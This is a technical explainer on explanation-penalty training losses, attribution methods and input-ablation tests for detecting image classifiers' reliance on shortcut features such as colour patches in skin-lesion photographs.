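# Models that pass explanation penalties while still relying on shortcut features

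## Shortcut features, annotation masks and explanation penalties

Developers add an explanation penalty to a model's training loss to discourage the model from using parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. An explanation method scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, and the penalty grows when the marked parts score high. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though the same losses work on text and on tables of numbers.

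A typical shortcut feature appears in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs labelled "benign" or "malignant" that many researchers use to train classifiers. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) report that 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved (46%) contain an elliptical coloured patch, which is a colour calibration chart. None of the 2,506 malignant images contains one. The patch has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, but a classifier that treats it as a sign that a lesion is benign labels nearly half of the benign images correctly without using the skin at all. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant test images, their classifier switched to "benign" on 69.5% of the images it had previously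 labelled correctly.

Labels alone cannot rule this out, because "no patch" and "cancerous" fit the malignant examples equally well. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, illustrates the problem with a story about a boy whose father points out sports cars from a motorway bridge. The boy concludes that a sports car is a red car. A person would correct him with an explanation. Similarly, an annotator can correct the classifier by outlining the patch in each photograph and marking it as irrelevant.

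The coloured patch is a *shortcut feature*, meaning a part or property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. The lesion's outline and pigment are *core features*, which should determine the prediction. *Marked features* are those the annotator labels as irrelevant, and the *mask* is an array of the same shape as the input, with 1 on marked features and 0 elsewhere. Some authors use 1 for relevant features, but every formula below uses 1 for irrelevant ones. A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its predictions over the inputs of interest change when that feature is changed and the rest are held fixed. One way to measure reliance on the patch is to paste one next to a malignant lesion and see how the prediction changes.

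The features marked in a mask can differ from the features a model uses as shortcuts. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2020), Rieger, Singh and colleagues produced masks for the ISIC patches automatically by dividing each photograph into segments and keeping those whose average colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch. Rieger and colleagues also noticed that rulers appear in roughly 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and that their networks had learned this pattern too, which a mask of the patches does not address. Other shortcuts cannot be masked separately from the features a model should use. For example, if every handwritten 3 in a training set is the same colour, the colour occupies exactly the pixels that carry the digit's shape.

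### How attribution methods compute their scores

Penalising a model for using marked features requires a numerical proxy for that use. Explanation penalties compute this proxy from an *attribution*, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. A *saliency map* displays these scores as an image.

The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel, using a single pass of back-propagation (the algorithm that computes derivatives through a network). For each pixel, they keep the largest absolute derivative across its colour channels. The gradient gives a linear approximation to the class score around that image, so a high value means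 that a tiny change to the pixel would strongly affect the score.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and averages their gradient maps. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well in their examples, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

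A different weakness of the gradient is that it can be zero for a feature that mattered, because the output has already levelled off at the input in question. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, accumulating gradients on the way. The resulting *integrated gradient* of feature $i$ for a model $F$ is

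$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In practice, approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

*Occlusion* uses no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) cover each portion of the image in turn with a grey box and record how the classifier's output changes.

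Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which holds feature maps, coarse grids of activations that respond to visual patterns. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. For VGG-16, the type of network in the skin-lesion experiments, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches over the image.

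### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The idea of training against an attribution on marked features goes back to *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Drucker and Le Cun had penalised input gradients across the whole input in 1992, and other researchers had used annotators' rationales to train support vector machines and some text classifiers. Ross and colleagues combined these approaches by penalising a neural network's input gradient only on the features marked in a mask. Input gradients were attractive partly because they are fast to compute. On a digit-recognition task, they took 0.000045 seconds per image, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model to the predictions on many altered copies of the input.

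For $N$ training examples with $D$ features and $K$ classes, their loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class of example $n$ and 0 for the others, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $m_{nd}$ is the mask.

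The term without a $\lambda$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The $\lambda_1$ term is the explanation penalty. It takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to each input feature, multiplies it by the mask so that only marked features remain, and squares the result. The $\lambda_2$ term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small.

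Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they performed best in practice, and summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. With two classes the penalised quantity simplifies. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Then

$$\nabla_x\big(\log \hat y_1 + \log \hat y_2\big) = (\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)\,\nabla_x (z_1 - z_2).$$

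So the penalty acts on the gradient of the difference between the logits, scaled by the model's confidence. It vanishes where both probabilities equal one half. This is slightly awkward, because those points form the boundary between the classes, which the penalty is meant to shape.

The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant features but does not enlarge them on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients on relevant features but decided against it, because these gradients should often be small far from the decision boundary and their right size is not known in advance. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked features, because annotators make mistakes. Examples without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so the method can use a partly annotated dataset.

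The usual way to set $\lambda_1$, trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data, is unreliable if the validation photographs contain the same patches as the training photographs, because a model that uses the patches scores well on both. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have roughly equal magnitudes, which in most of their experiments meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$. An error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a value far too large made the cross-entropy negligible and left the model no better than random guessing. This rule requires no data free of the shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen value is strong enough, because neither loss term measures how much the model relies on the shortcut.

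The penalty also requires the optimiser to compute second derivatives. It contains a derivative with respect to the input, and gradient descent differentiates the whole loss with respect to the parameters, which produces a mixed derivative of the form $\partial^2 \log \hat y / \partial\theta\,\partial x$. Software computes this by back-propagating once to get the input gradient, then back-propagating again through that computation. For example, if $f(x) = wx$, the input gradient is $w$ and the penalty is $\lambda_1 w^2$. The penalty's derivative is $2\lambda_1 w$, so gradient descent on the penalty shrinks $w$ towards zero.

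The explanation penalty roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Rieger and colleagues measured 11.2 seconds per pass through a digit dataset with the penalty and 4.7 seconds without it, and peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. On the skin-lesion photographs, memory limited them to batches of 16 images when they trained with the penalty.

### GradMask and later variants

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to medical scans that come with a radiologist's outline of the tumour or organ. Its annotation is 1 on the lesion and the penalty uses one minus the annotation, so in the convention used here the marked features are everything outside the lesion. This assumes more than marking a patch does, because it covers shortcuts outside the lesion that nobody has noticed but also treats all the surrounding tissue as irrelevant.

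The basic version penalises the gradient of the output for the unhealthy class. The version that Simpson and colleagues tested, which they call "contrast", uses the difference between the outputs for the unhealthy class, $\hat y_1$, and the healthy class, $\hat y_0$:

$$L = \sum_{x}\left( L_{\text{class}} + \left\| \, m \odot \frac{\partial\, |\hat y_1 - \hat y_0|}{\partial x} \right\|_2 \right),$$

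where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Their reasoning is that a feature which moves both outputs together does not help to tell the classes apart, so only its effect on the gap needs suppressing. If $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ are logits, this is the same difference that appeared in the two-class case above, but without the confidence factor, and the penalty no longer fades when the model is unsure.

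Later work varies the explanation method within a common loss, which adds $\lambda$ times an explanation loss to the prediction loss. The explanation loss compares an attribution with the annotation. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes versions that replace the input gradient with Grad-CAM or with influence functions, which use second-order derivatives. Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of features and a remainder. It runs during the forward pass, so it avoids computing the gradient of a gradient.

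Researchers have never agreed on a name for this field. Ross's thesis uses "explanation regularization". Friedrich and colleagues use "explanatory interactive machine learning", in which a user inspects a model's explanations and corrects them over repeated rounds. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses "machine learning from explanations" and calls the 2017 loss the seminal approach. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses "explanation-guided learning", which also covers methods that use the annotations to alter the training images.

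### From a low penalty to a claim about the model

People use these losses to train a model that does not use the patch. When the penalty is low at the end of training, they infer that the attribution on the marked features is low, and that the model therefore does not rely on those features.

A small explanation penalty limits the size of the attributions it penalises. In the 2017 loss, the penalty is a sum of squares, so if the sum (before multiplication by $\lambda_1$) equals $R$, no single penalised derivative can exceed $\sqrt{R}$ in size. This bound applies to the attribution used in the loss, on the training images. It does not by itself extend to Grad-CAM or occlusion scores, or to new photographs.

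The dispute is over whether attribution shows reliance. Reliance concerns how the score changes when healthy skin replaces the patch, which is a large change to the image, while the input gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the patch. In a linear model with score $w \cdot x + b$, the derivative with respect to feature $d$ is $w_d$ everywhere, and changing the feature by any amount $\Delta$ changes the score by $w_d\Delta$, so a zero gradient means that the feature has no effect. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient at a photograph is reliable only for small changes to that photograph.

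Ross and colleagues reasoned that constraining a model's explanations should also constrain its behaviour, provided the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. They acknowledged that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, and in the same passage called them necessarily faithful to the model. Both remarks are correct about a derivative, which describes local behaviour exactly, but the inference needs explanations that also hold for large changes to the input. Their experiments gave them some reason for confidence, since accuracy recovered on test data in which the shortcut no longer matched the label.

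Most later work assumes that the condition holds. Rieger and colleagues assume a truthful explanation method. Friedrich and colleagues assume that the explanation methods are correct, but add that this is an open question. Others doubt it. Ghitu and colleagues point to evidence that imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter its gradient, and *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes many popular explanation methods as "bad proxies of models' behavior".

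Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish between the *plausibility* and *fidelity* of an attribution. Plausibility is how well the attribution matches the features that people say should matter. Fidelity is how well it matches the features that change the model's output when altered. An explanation penalty optimises plausibility directly, and it increases fidelity only if improving one happens to improve the other. A skin-lesion classifier could therefore finish training with a saliency map that gives coloured patches little or no importance, yet still call a melanoma benign when a patch lies next to it. Dembinsky and colleagues write that whether optimising explanations changes the decision strategy in the intended way "remains an empirical question".

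## Measuring reliance by changing the input

A developer can measure reliance directly, without computing any attribution, by changing the marked feature and recording what happens to the output. These tests have faults too, most of which arise because removing something from an image means putting something else in its place.

### Removing, inserting and swapping a feature

An *ablation test* removes or replaces a feature. For the skin-lesion photographs, that could mean painting healthy skin over the coloured patch. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect as

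$$\Delta(x) = z_k(x) - z_k(x^{-}),$$

where $x^{-}$ is the same image without the feature and $z_k$ is the logit of the class that the model predicted for the original image $x$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the feature supported the prediction. The logit can fall a long way without changing the predicted class, so a developer who only counts changed labels will underestimate reliance. A $\Delta$ of zero is harder to interpret, because another feature may have been enough on its own.

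An insertion test adds the shortcut to an image that lacks it, as Nauta and colleagues did when they pasted patches next to malignant lesions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turn this into a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that lack the shortcut and that the model does not already assign to the shortcut's class, add the shortcut, and measure the fraction that switch to that class. They treat a model as reliant if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every shortcut they tried.

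A test can also show the model the shortcut without the core feature. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They then covered the box around each object with copies of the background. Guessing would give 11% accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 17.8% on these images after ordinary ImageNet training, and 43.6% after training on the nine classes alone. High accuracy on such images means the model has learned to predict the class from the background. It does not show whether the model would still follow the background when an object of a different class stands in front of it.

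A *swap test* creates that conflict by giving the shortcut the value that belongs to another class. Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. The accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 96.2% on the original photographs to 76.3%. Most of this drop came from the cutting and pasting itself, which leaves visible traces. When they pasted the objects onto different backgrounds from the *same* class, accuracy still fell to 82.3%. The remaining 6 points measure the effect of a misleading background. For networks trained on the nine classes alone, the corresponding gap was 13 to 22 points. These gaps are averages, but for 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class.

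A *shifted test set* applies the same idea to a whole dataset in which the correlation between shortcut and label is absent or reversed. The developer compares the model's accuracy on this set with its accuracy on ordinary test data. Nobody has to edit images if enough existing ones are exceptions to the correlation, but the ISIC archive has no exceptions to the link between coloured patches and benign lesions. Accuracy may also drop because the new images are harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A set that breaks only the link between patches and benign lesions would not expose a model that uses the rulers. Dembinsky and colleagues pair their shifted test set with images that contain only the foreground object or only the shortcut.

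All of these tests require someone to name the shortcut first. For marked features, the annotator has already done this.

### What to put in the gap

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so a developer who removes a patch has to fill the hole, often with black. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes that look like a photograph with black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was covered, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible. If blacking out a coloured patch changes a model's output, the cause could therefore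 be the added black pixels rather than the loss of the patch.

The fill colour matters too. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations, which depend on removing parts of the image, with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours little more than random rankings would.

One precaution is to apply the same change to a different region and compare the results. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) uses Gaussian noise instead of black, on the grounds that ImageNet models never see black regions in training. For one class, on which a ResNet-50 had 95.4% accuracy, noise on the regions labelled spurious reduced accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on the core regions reduced it by at most 4.6%. Noisy regions are also unfamiliar to the network, but if unfamiliarity alone explained the drop, noise should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both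 cases, unless the regions differed greatly in size.

A third difficulty is that the outline of a removed object can still indicate its class, as when the blacked-out area is shaped exactly like a bird. One of the test sets from Xiao and colleagues blacks out objects this way, and *OAMixer* (2022) calls it controversial whether a model should be able to classify those images, because the object's silhouette remains. *Corner Cases* (2025) hides the outline better by widening the masks and filling them with plausible background using an inpainting network, but the resulting images still contained cues to the class.

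Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the positions of removed pixels reveal about an image's class. They took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest. Then they trained a classifier on the positions of the removed pixels, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

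Their explanation uses mutual information, written $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $x'$ be the altered image, $Y$ its class and $B$ the pattern of removed positions. Then

$$I(x';Y) = I(x';Y \mid B) + I(B;Y) - I(B;Y \mid x').$$

The left side is the class information in the altered image. The first term on the right is the part from the remaining pixel values, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second term is the class information in the pattern itself, and the third is the class information the pattern would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the fill is a single fixed colour, the pattern is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

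This leak does the most harm when someone trains a model on the altered images, because the model can then learn what the holes mean.

### Retraining, and ways to avoid it

For several years, the standard way to handle unfamiliar inputs was to train new models on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to compare attribution methods. They compute an attribution for every training and test image, rank the pixels, and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. Then they train five new networks from scratch for each setting on the altered training set and measure their accuracy on the altered test set. A good attribution method should identify the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most.

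"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" makes its best argument for retraining with a control that replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. The original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unlike the network's training data rather than from the loss of information.

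After retraining, input gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and often worse. A variant of SmoothGrad that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them did far better than random.

ROAR does not reveal whether a particular classifier relies on a coloured patch, because it discards that classifier and trains a new one. Retraining on photographs without patches shows only how well a network can do without them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they explained. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant piece of information is removed.

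*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces ROAR's poor scores for well-founded methods to the same mismatch. An attribution concerns what the original model uses, but a retrained network can use anything left in the data, including features the original model ignored. Features with negative scores are a particular problem because they count as evidence for some other class. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves them in place, and the new network learns from them. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead, and retraining only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than keeping the features and retraining in full.

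*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias in ROAR, related to how blurry an attribution map is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar inputs, but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

Rong and colleagues avoid retraining the model by making the removed pixels harder to detect. They fill each one with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones). When removed pixels are next to each other, the researchers solve for their values together. They also add a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging. With this fill, the ranking of attribution methods was nearly the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation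 was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first, compared with 0.15 when they used a fixed colour. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts removed, and never removes more during the test than during fine-tuning. The random parts do not depend on any attribution, so their shape cannot reveal the class. However, the test uses the fine-tuned model as a substitute for the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem for text by training the model to tolerate missing words during its normal fine-tuning, so the model tested is also the model used. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets.

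Vision transformers offer a neater way to remove parts of an image, because they divide it into square tokens and, unlike convolutional networks, can process an incomplete set. When Jain and colleagues left tokens out, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction, even with large parts of the image missing. When its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

The cleanest comparison uses two versions of an input that differ only in the shortcut. Wang and Lu take such pairs from datasets that other researchers built by pasting objects onto backgrounds. In Waterbirds, for example, they keep the bird and replace only the land or water behind it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content being tested and, as a check, also deletes the same amount of content at random.

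Wang and Lu also found that the effect of removing a shortcut depends on where in the network it is removed. They replaced the internal activations at the shortcut's position with those from the shortcut-free image, one layer at a time. This undid most of the shortcut's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the effect had spread to other positions. An ablation test should therefore alter the input itself.

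### A shortcut that a perfect removal misses

Suppose that a developer solves all of these problems and can remove a coloured patch without leaving a trace. The test can still fail. Let $c$ be 1 if the lesion looks benign and 0 if it looks malignant, and let $s$ be 1 if the photograph contains a patch and 0 if it does not. The model's output, its score for "benign", is

$$f(c,s) = 1 - (1-c)(1-s), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} = 1 - c .$$

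This model predicts "benign" if either the lesion or the patch indicates it. The last column of the table shows a different model, $g(c,s) = cs$, which predicts "benign" only if both indicate it.

| Lesion looks benign ($c$) | Patch present ($s$) | $f = 1-(1-c)(1-s)$ | $g = cs$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a benign lesion with a patch. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $s$ there is $1 - 1 = 0$, so a gradient map gives the patch no importance. Removing the patch leads to the second row, where $f$ is still 1. Both checks suggest that the model ignores patches. But adding a patch next to a malignant lesion, which moves from the fourth row to the third, changes the output from 0 to 1, so the patch alone produces a wrong diagnosis.

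Integrated gradients would have detected the reliance on the patch. At the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the derivative with respect to $s$ is $1-\alpha$, which integrates to 1/2, so the patch gets half of the credit. This happens because the path passes through inputs where the benign appearance is only partly present, and the patch still changes the output there.

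An explanation penalty based on the input gradient could miss the problem. If annotators draw masks only on photographs that contain a patch, and only benign lesions have patches, then every masked example is in the first row, where the derivative is already zero. The penalty is therefore zero before training has corrected anything. The derivative is 1 for malignant lesions, but those photographs contain no patch to mark.

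For $g$ the test results are reversed. Pasting a patch next to a malignant lesion doesn't change the output, but removing the patch from a benign one changes it from 1 to 0. A developer therefore needs both a removal test and an insertion test, or a swap test that covers both malignant lesions with patches and benign lesions without them. Dependence like that in $g$ is common in practice. Xiao and colleagues compared predictions image by image and found that their networks needed the right sort of background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly.

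### Saliency maps and behaviour without a penalty

When a model has not been trained to produce a particular saliency map, its map may or may not match its behaviour. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) report a match in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so the background alone was enough for a prediction. The saliency maps highlighted the background.

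To measure this, they compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map that covered the background evenly, although two scored below 0.1. All of them scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second ideal map, which was weighted by the method's own attribution for the empty background. High scores are easier to get in the second comparison because the ideal map depends partly on the output of the method being tested.

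The maps were less useful to people than these scores suggest. In a study, 54 participants rated their willingness to recommend a model on a scale from 1 to 5. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for the background-reliant model and 4 for a sound one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the background-reliant model.

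Two more recent experiments also planted a shortcut and found that the maps highlighted it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to a growing share of the dog images in CIFAR-10. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships with the patch and more dogs without it, so it failed tests that inserted the patch and tests that removed it. The fraction of attribution on the patch also rose.

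The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses a white square in the corner of an image as a sign for "automobile". On images with the square, the peak of the gradient map fell inside it 96% of the time, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. On images without the square, the peaks still fell on that corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. These maps may be accurate, if the absence of the square counts as evidence against "automobile" in the network's prediction. But someone looking at a heat map over an empty corner has to guess which missing feature affected the prediction.

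Saliency maps can also highlight features that don't help the classifier. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values. The patch carried no information about the class, and covering the corner barely affected test accuracy. Gradient maps still had nonzero values on the patch throughout the test data. Of the methods they compared, only DeepLIFT and their own method, RectGrad, gave the patch little attribution.

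Kim and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps can be "untruthful" is too strong for the input gradient, because the class score does respond to tiny changes in the patch. They used the same patch in every image, so nothing in training would have made the network insensitive to changes in it. The gradient measured this sensitivity, which plays no part in telling the classes apart. In a separate experiment on 100 images, they switched off internal activations at random. Switching off activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead much more than switching off those on the background, where much of the noise in the maps tends to appear.

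Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution maps help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the planted feature. When the tag was present, maps from the reliant networks resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarities of 0.47 to 0.88 depending on the task and the attribution method. No method reliably revealed the blur.

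Normal networks did not rely on the tag, but when it was in the image, their maps resembled the ideal map of the tag almost as closely as the reliant networks' maps did, with scores of 0.41 to 0.81. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the reliant network and 0.76 on the normal one. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from this which network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the reliant and normal networks on images without the tag, the only images a developer would have if nobody suspected a tag. They conclude that the maps fail to reveal the shortcut on these images, but their scores support this less clearly than they suggest. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. This difference is of little practical use, though,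 because a developer usually has one network and no normal one to compare it with.

Their study with 200 participants is better evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on a shortcut. The median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, and warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower either figure. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests a model's dependence on concepts the user supplies.

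### Four combinations of map and behaviour

A map is clean if it gives the marked features little or no attribution. A model with a clean map may or may not rely on those features, and the same is true of a model with an unclean map.

- If the map is unclean and the model relies on the feature, the map is a correct warning. The birds on sky backgrounds are an example, and so are the dogs with patches.
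- If the map is unclean but the model does not rely on the feature, the map is a false alarm. This happened with the tag in the normal networks. A developer who adds an explanation penalty in response will reduce the attribution without fixing any fault in the predictions.
- If the map is clean and the model does not rely on the feature, training has achieved what the developer wanted. The evidence for this has to include removal and insertion tests, or a swap test in both directions, because the map would look the same if the model did rely on the feature.
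- If the map is clean and the model relies on the feature, the model passes inspection and fails in use. The function $f$ above behaves like this on every benign lesion with a patch. The developer finds out only by putting a patch next to a malignant lesion.

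## Experiments in which explanation penalties reduced shortcut use

In several experiments, researchers trained a network with an explanation penalty and then tested it on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The penalty often raised accuracy sharply, in some cases to the level of a network trained on data without the shortcut. These results are the main reason to think that penalising attributions can change what a model relies on.

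### Planted shortcuts in small networks

The standard test is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made by adding a 4 by 4 pixel grey square to a random corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images the square's brightness was $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a network could identify the digit from the square alone. In the test images the brightness was random. Their two-hidden-layer network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits but 55% after training on the decoys. When they marked the squares and added the input-gradient penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

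They found the same effect in tabular data. They added four measurements of iris flowers to the tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, so that either group of columns predicted the label. Without a penalty, the network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test data. With a penalty on the iris columns, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them. Both experiments measured accuracy on altered data, which a network cannot improve just by producing a cleaner saliency map.

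Ross and colleagues' toy colour experiment relied on attribution instead. They generated images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule is enough to classify the images, so you can't tell from accuracy which one a network uses. The input gradients were consistently largest at the corners. When the researchers marked the corners, the largest gradients moved to the top row. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the dataset, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

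Other groups got the same result on the original Decoy MNIST, which Heo and colleagues later made harder. Rieger and colleagues raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0% with the input-gradient penalty and to 97.2% with contextual decomposition. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) replaced the digits with pictures of clothing, and the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 48% to 85%.

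In the broadest of the early comparisons, Friedrich and colleagues ran six methods on decoy digits, decoy clothing and the ISIC skin lesions. They measured accuracy, and they measured attribution as the share of the marked area where it exceeds a threshold. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent. The last column is the share of the coloured patches that Grad-CAM highlighted.

| Method | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, accuracy | Skin lesions, accuracy | Skin patches highlighted |
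|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 35.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 0.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 28.5 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 5.4 |
| Reward for attribution on core features | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 22.0 |
| Extra training images with altered marked pixels | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 36.6 |

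On both decoy datasets, a network trained with the input-gradient penalty scored as well as one trained without the squares, which scored 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing. Rewarding attribution on the clothing had no effect, because a network can use both the clothing and the square.

Friedrich and colleagues also ran a control in which they moved the masks to a region that contained neither the square nor the digit. The gradient penalty then improved accuracy on digits by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks, so most of its benefit came from the annotation. Contextual decomposition improved accuracy by 17.8 points with the misplaced masks and 18.2 with the correct ones, so most of its benefit did not come from information about where the shortcut was.

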